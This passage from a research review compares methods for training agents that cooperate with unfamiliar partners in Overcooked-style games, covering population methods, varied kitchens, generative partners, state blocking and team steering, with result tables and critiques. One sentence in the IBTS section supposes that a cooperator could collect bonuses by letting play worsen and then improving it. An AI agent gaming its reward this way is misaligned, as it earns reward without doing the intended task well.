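| CoMeDi | 1.56 ± 0.39 | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 86 ± 31 |
| MEP | 1.45 ± 0.46 | 0.72 ± 0.14 | 1.30 ± 0.17 | 34 ± 38 |
| FCP | 0.93 ± 0.31 | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 1.27 ± 0.09 | 41 ± 52 |
| Self-play | 1.01 ± 0.25 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 1.21 ± 0.12 | 63 ± 65 |

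The next table gives the worst-case scores.

| Population | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-Prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 31 ± 45 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 ± 0.52 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 11 ± 1 |
| MEP | 0.62 ± 0.57 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 2 ± 4 |
| FCP | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0 ± 0 |
| Self-play | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 1.04 ± 0.14 | 0 ± 0 |

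PopGen came first in every column of both tables, but many of the leads are smaller than the variation between runs. Of its average scores, only the one in Predator-Prey has error bars that don't overlap with any rival's. In Rendezvous, PopGen and CoMeDi had almost the same worst-case score. In Overcooked, the standard deviation of PopGen's worst-case score is larger than the score itself, so the cooperator must have failed almost completely with at least one partner in some runs.

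The Overcooked average also depends on one partner, the cook who loads the pot and starts it. With that cook, PopGen's cooperator scored 341 and CoMeDi's scored 81. If that cook were excluded, CoMeDi would lead by 88 to 47. With the two cooks who serve soup but never fetch onions, CoMeDi's cooperator scored 141 and 112, while PopGen's scored 53 with each. Unlike the self-play and FCP cooperators, PopGen's changed jobs to suit its partner, but with these two cooks it put only about five onions per game in the pot, compared with 10 to 13 for CoMeDi's.

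Some of the rival populations were weak. Teiletche and colleagues examined 20 of the self-play partners in Overcooked and found that they mostly moved onions around. Serving soup made up less than 1% of each partner's recorded actions. The researchers describe this as a collapse in variety, but the partners also lacked competence, which longer training might have fixed. FCP had the same problem because it used checkpoints from the same runs.

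A second experiment gives better evidence that variety helped, because little besides the population changed. The researchers trained Overcooked cooperators with pools of eight partners that had one, two, three, four, six or eight different behaviours, filling the remaining places with copies. They generated five populations for each number of behaviours and kept the amount of training constant. Semantic diversity rose from 0 with one behaviour to 0.51 with four, then levelled off. The average score followed the same pattern, rising 34% with the fourth behaviour and improving little after that. With one or two behaviours, every cooperator failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average worst-case score was well above zero, reaching as much as 39.

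Each of the four test partners either fills pots or serves soup, so a cooperator needs practice with both kinds of cook. A pool with one or two behaviours can easily lack one kind. The early gains may therefore come from covering a few necessary jobs rather than from diversity in general, and a game with more jobs or conventions might require more than four behaviours.

Teiletche and colleagues also trained cooperators with partners that learned from written rewards, using the same descriptions as for the code partners. The code partners produced better cooperators in all four games and followed their descriptions more closely, with an average adherence of 0.66 compared with 0.43. This fits the idea that partners are more useful when they follow their descriptions, but another possible explanation is that partners trained on a poor reward play badly.

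### Archives and the opposite result in Overcooked

Of the methods here that generate cooperative partners, only PLAN-QD is a quality-diversity algorithm in the strict sense, because it keeps an archive of elites. SemDiv checks that each partner is new and meaningful, but it doesn't compare partners of the same type to keep the better one. PopGen balances quality and diversity when it selects descriptions, but it keeps no archive of elites. Once it has a program for a description, it doesn't search for a better player of the same kind.

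QD search can also work on policies written as code. *Quality-Diversity Self-Play* uses a language model to write policies for a competitive pursuit game, and it finds better policies than versions that optimize only for quality or only for diversity. A cooperative version could use PopGen's programs as candidates and fill an archive based on how they play. Srikanth and colleagues also suggest code as a cheaper replacement for their acting models, though they expect personality and communication to be hard to program.

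PopGen found that more diversity helped, but in the Overcooked study the most diverse population, made by QD, trained the worst cooperator. PopGen measured diversity as the distance between written descriptions, while the Overcooked study used the spread of event counts in actual play. The comparisons also differed. PopGen compared smaller and larger sets from one generator, while the Overcooked study compared five methods whose populations differed in many ways at once.

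The populations also differ. PopGen's partners are separate programs, many with a definite job, while the QD partners all came from one trained agent and may have kept its habits. But event counts also describe who does which job, so varied jobs alone can't explain PopGen's success.

The test partners may matter most. PopGen's Overcooked partners each do part of the work and leave the rest, which is how a person or a language model would naturally describe a style of play. PopGen's models had no access to these partners, but the resemblance probably helped. The QD study used ZSC-Eval's trained partners, which also act on the game's reward and can switch between jobs. Neither study tested the other's population, so the results don't show which would train the better cooperator under equal conditions.

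Teiletche and colleagues also did not test PopGen with people, which they acknowledge is still necessary. A language model can describe styles of play that people recognise, but real players may mix several styles, change their minds halfway through a game or make mistakes that nobody would think to describe.

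## What are the alternatives to searching for varied partners?

Every population described so far has a finite number of partners, and people will behave in ways that none of those partners do. Some researchers therefore vary the kitchen instead of the partner, or use recorded play to build a model that can generate new partners on demand. Two papers from May 2026 describe other approaches. One penalises a partner for entering parts of the game it would normally pass through, and the other rewards the cooperator for steering its team towards high-scoring play.

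### One partner, many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, train an agent only with copies of itself but change the task from game to game. Population training averages the score over partners, while their method, CEC, averages it over tasks:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\left[J_m(\pi,\pi)\right]$$

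Here $J_m$ is the team's return in task $m$, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the range of tasks.

Varying the layout during self-play can help agents cooperate with strangers, even though self-play tends to produce private conventions. In a simple example, two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn points while they stand on two different green squares. If the layout never changes, one pair may settle on the red agent going up and the blue agent going down, while another pair settles on the reverse. If the squares and starting positions move every game, neither rule works, and each agent has to watch where the other is heading.

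The CEC agent scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in the fixed layout, which it had not trained on. Ideal play would score 0.955. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) had trained on that layout but did worse, and it failed when the squares moved. CEC never reached a positive score without a network that had memory.

For Overcooked, the kitchen generator takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, scatters onions, plates, pots and serving counters where the cooks can reach them, and sometimes rotates the result. It can make about $10^{17}$ kitchens. Jha and colleagues kept the five standard kitchens out of CEC's training and trained every method for 3 billion steps. CEC still scored higher in cross-play in those five kitchens than self-play, FCP or E3T, which had trained in them. In 100 other new kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero. The researchers suggest that agents trained in one kitchen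 learn specific movements, such as walking to the third square from the left, rather than the task those movements accomplish.

Eighty people then played in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Teams with CEC outscored teams with FCP but not teams with E3T. People still rated CEC the better teammate, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues think it learned to give way because that helps in almost any kitchen.

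Adding varied partners to varied kitchens can make coordination worse. CEC's average cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28 when its training partner made half its moves at random, as in E3T. The researchers attribute the drop to the extra noise and expect a larger network and longer training to help. Random moves are a crude kind of variety, so CECP, from *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, instead trains a population of self-play agents across many generated environments and then trains a cooperator with it.

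The choice of training kitchens also matters. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) selects them from 6,000 generated kitchens. Selecting by the agent's score worked better than selecting by regret, an estimate of how far that score falls short of the best possible.

### Kitchens from a quality-diversity search

Placing objects at random gives the researcher little control over what a kitchen requires of the team. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, had already used a quality-diversity (QD) search to get that control. They trained a neural network on kitchens designed by people to turn a list of numbers into a similar floor plan. Many of its kitchens were unusable because a pot was missing or nobody could reach the onions, so another program made the smallest change that fixed each one.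 The QD algorithm CMA-ME then searched over the lists of numbers.

The objective rewarded teams for filling two orders quickly. In one search, the measures were the differences between the robot and the human in onions handled, plates handled and orders delivered. A planning program controlled the robot, and a simple scripted player stood in for the human.

The same two players divided the work very differently depending on the kitchen's layout, so a player who seems domineering may just be responding to the layout. In one kitchen, everything lay in a row, and whoever arrived first blocked the other and did the whole job. In others, each player had a pot nearby and they shared the work equally.

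Twenty-seven people tried 12 of the kitchens with the robot. Workloads were more unequal in the kitchens chosen to produce unequal workloads, at least for onions and orders, and both players were active at once more often in the kitchens chosen for smooth teamwork. The simulated players had also got stuck more in some kitchens than in others, but this difference disappeared with human players because they quickly gave way.

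Fontaine and colleagues did not train a cooperator in these kitchens, but an archive of them could supply CEC's training tasks, with equal practice in kitchens that favour one busy cook and kitchens that favour two. The kitchens might need remeasuring as the cooperator learned, because the measures depend on who is playing. When the simulated human made half its moves at random, the kitchens' new onion differences correlated with the original ones at only 0.46, compared with 0.85 without the random moves.

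### Partners from a generative model

GAMMA, which TALENTS later built on, makes new partners by learning from the play of existing ones. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, use a variational autoencoder, the same kind of network as in TALENTS. Its encoder $q$ compresses a record of play $\tau$ into 16 numbers, $z$, and its decoder $p$ predicts the next action, $a_t$, from $z$ and the play so far, $\tau_{<t}$. Training maximises

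$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\left[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the descriptions close to a standard normal distribution, so a random draw from that distribution should describe a plausible player. GAMMA draws a new $z$ before each training game and uses the decoder as the partner. A draw between two known styles should produce a player with an intermediate style.

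The records can come from artificial agents or people. If only a few human games are available, GAMMA can first learn from artificial play, then adjust the decoder to the human games and draw $z$ from around the average $z$ for those games. Liang and colleagues call this human-adaptive sampling.

They tested nine cooperators with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder version that adds tomato soup. The table shows the average scores of cooperators trained directly with each set of partners and of cooperators trained with partners that GAMMA generated from that set. "Human imitation" is a model trained to copy recorded human play.

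| Source of partners | Counter Circuit: direct | GAMMA | With tomatoes: direct | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human imitation | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP and human games, human-adaptive | – | 91 | – | 93 |

GAMMA raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, and raised it most for the FCP population. The gain for MEP in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant. The human-adaptive version's lead over the cooperator trained directly with human imitation was also not significant in the tomato kitchen, which suggests that a few dozen recorded games can help as much as a sophisticated population.

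GAMMA's main weakness is that it can't be relied on to produce a partner style that is missing from its training data, though it can blend the styles that are there. In the tomato kitchen, a team that mixes onion and tomato strategies can spoil the soup. CoMeDi's population contained no tomato cooks, and GAMMA, trained on that population, never produced one either.

Preparing for poor or uncooperative partners can also hurt performance, and Li and colleagues suggest this may explain why TALENTS and GAMMA lost in Forced Coordination. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) extends the generative approach to games where the partner can move out of sight and adds networks that estimate where the partner is and what it is doing.

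### State blocking

The method in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* needs neither a stored population nor new kitchens. It still varies the partners, but it does so with a single partner policy that has to avoid different situations in different games. The method picks a state that came up earlier in training and penalises the partner for getting close to it:

$$\tilde r_t=r_t-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s\in\tilde S}\frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1}-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon}$$

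Here $\tilde S$ is the set of blocked states, which usually has one member, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A cook who normally walks clockwise round the counter might learn to go the other way, or to pass onions across it. Only the partner receives the blocked state as an input. The cooperator earns only the ordinary reward, and plays half its games with copies of itself and half with the partner.

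Some states are essential. For example, a cook is useless if it can't go near the onions. The method therefore estimates $\Delta V$, the return lost by blocking a state, and chooses which states to block with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\Delta V}$. During training, $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1. Every state is equally likely to be blocked at first, but by the end, a state is only 14% as likely to be blocked if doing so would reduce the return by 2 points as it is if doing so wouldn't reduce the return at all.

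The researchers trained ten agents with each method and paired agents from different runs of the same method. The table shows their cross-play scores.

| Kitchen | Self-play | FCP | E3T | GAMMA | CEC | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 165 | 182 | 219 | 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 226 | 240 | 251 | 493 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 98 | 142 | 175 | 316 |
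| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 105 | 129 | 81 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 38 | 74 | 52 | 168 |

State blocking scored highest in four kitchens and nearly tied with self-play in the fifth. Much of this was due to the blocked partners, since removing them cut the score in Counter Circuit from 168 to 38.

The size of the lead is less certain. The researchers tuned $\alpha$ and the number of blocked states separately for each of the five kitchens, using the same kind of cross-play score as the table, but used a single setting for each rival method across all five. Some of the rival methods also look poorly trained. In Asymmetric Advantages, one of the easier kitchens, E3T, GAMMA and CEC scored only about half as much as plain self-play. FCP beat CEC in four of the five kitchens after 30 million training steps, whereas Jha and colleagues trained FCP for 3 billion steps and found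 CEC ahead on average.

Results were closer when forty people played one-minute games in all five kitchens. Their teams delivered an average of 2.9 soups with state blocking, 2.6 with E3T and 1.4 with either FCP or GAMMA. State blocking also led to the fewest collisions per delivery. E3T trailed FCP in every row of the table but delivered almost twice as many soups with people, so cross-play between runs of one method poorly predicts how these agents rank with human partners.

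### Steering the team

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that a varied population is not enough, especially for teams of three or more. They share Ni and colleagues' concern that the cooperator may settle for one safe strategy, and add that when rewards are rare, the partners may never discover good teamwork. In a three-cook kitchen called Pipeline, where the cooks have to pass onions from one to the next, agents trained with two standard methods earned 63% and 68% less than a simple hand-written passing strategy.

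Their method, influence-based team steering (IBTS), keeps a diversity bonus like MEP's and adds two further rewards. While it trains a pool of five teams, it rewards each agent for prompting useful actions by its teammates:

$$I_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\max(0,\ q_{ij}-b_j)}{n-1}$$

Here $I_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, $n$ is the number of agents, and $b_j$ is the predicted chance that teammate $j$ will take an important action within four steps. $q_{ij}$ is the same prediction, but also based on agent $i$'s latest action. If putting an onion on the counter raises that chance from 20% to 50% in a two-cook team, the cook who put it there receives a reward of 0.3 before weighting.

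Another network then learns to tell the five teams apart from 20 steps of play. During the cooperator's training, it estimates the probability $p_t(m)$ that the current game resembles team $m$. Each team has a quality score $S(m)$ between 0 and 1, which gives the current play an estimated quality of

$$Q_t=\sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

The cooperator earns a bonus whenever $Q$ is higher ten steps later. Suppose play looks 80% like a team with a quality of 0.2 and 20% like a team with a quality of 1, so $Q$ is 0.36. If it resembles both equally ten steps later, $Q$ is 0.6 and the bonus is 0.24 before weighting. Falls in $Q$ carry no penalty, so a cooperator could in principle collect bonuses by letting play get worse and then improving it.

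With language-model partners that had different personalities, IBTS averaged 187, GAMMA 159, MEP 134 and FCP 111. Sheng and Paleja then recruited 30 people. Ten played alone with each agent, and the other 20 formed ten pairs, with each pair joining an agent to make a team of three. IBTS's gains were significant in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In the two-cook Pipeline, teams averaged 251 with IBTS, 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. In the three-cook version of Forced Coordination, they averaged 479 with IBTS, 435 with MEP and 423 with GAMMA.

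IBTS keeps the diversity bonus, so these results are better evidence for supplementing diversity than for replacing it. The human study also doesn't separate the effect of steering from the effect of the influence reward, which may simply have produced more competent training partners.

### Combining the alternatives with a QD population

None of these studies used a QD population of partners, though all four methods could. GAMMA would be the easiest to combine with one, because it needs only records of play, which an archive of teams can supply in any quantity. Testing this combination might help explain why the QD population trained the worst cooperator in the 2026 Overcooked comparison. GAMMA blends similar partners, so it could help if the problem was too little practice with each partner. But if the partners had all inherited the same conventions from one starting agent, GAMMA would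 reproduce those conventions.

State blocking could supply variety that the QD population lacked. Researchers studying it found that it mainly changes the routes agents take, not the essential jobs they do. The QD search varied how much of each job a cook did but did not account for routes. A cooperator could divide its training among both kinds of partner and copies of itself.

An archive of whole teams would supply the teams with known scores that IBTS needs. But IBTS's recognition network has only had to distinguish five teams, so a researcher would probably need to pick a small, varied subset of the archive. CEC would be the hardest to combine with quality-diversity search, because a partner trained in only one kitchen is useless in the next. The search would have to test every candidate in many kitchens and choose measures that mean the same thing in all of them.

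### A fair comparison at equal cost

A fair test would give every method the same total compute, including the compute used to make its partners. If each of the 25,000 tests in the Overcooked QD search was a single 400-step game, the search took 10 million steps, in addition to the 50 million that trained the cooperator. IBTS uses 150 million steps to train its five teams and another 50 million for each position in the team.

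The number of training steps is an imperfect measure of how long training takes. In the state-blocking study, CEC ran for 20 times as many steps as self-play needed for all five kitchens, but took less than six times as long. Whether CEC or FCP is faster also depends on how many kitchens the cooperator has to work in. CEC's single run took 44 hours, while FCP took just over three hours per kitchen, so CEC becomes faster at about 14 kitchens. Results for familiar and new kitchens would need separate tables.

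Each method should also have the same set of actions and get the same amount of tuning, using partners that are not in the final test. Sheng and Paleja left TALENTS out of their comparison because it chooses among ready-made tasks rather than individual moves. The final test should include people, partners from several methods, and at least one game that requires more communication than the original Overcooked.

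Researchers could measure what the QD population contributes by running each alternative with and without it, using the same total computation. The version without it would use the time saved for more training or more self-play partners. If the totals differed, any improvement might come from the extra computation.
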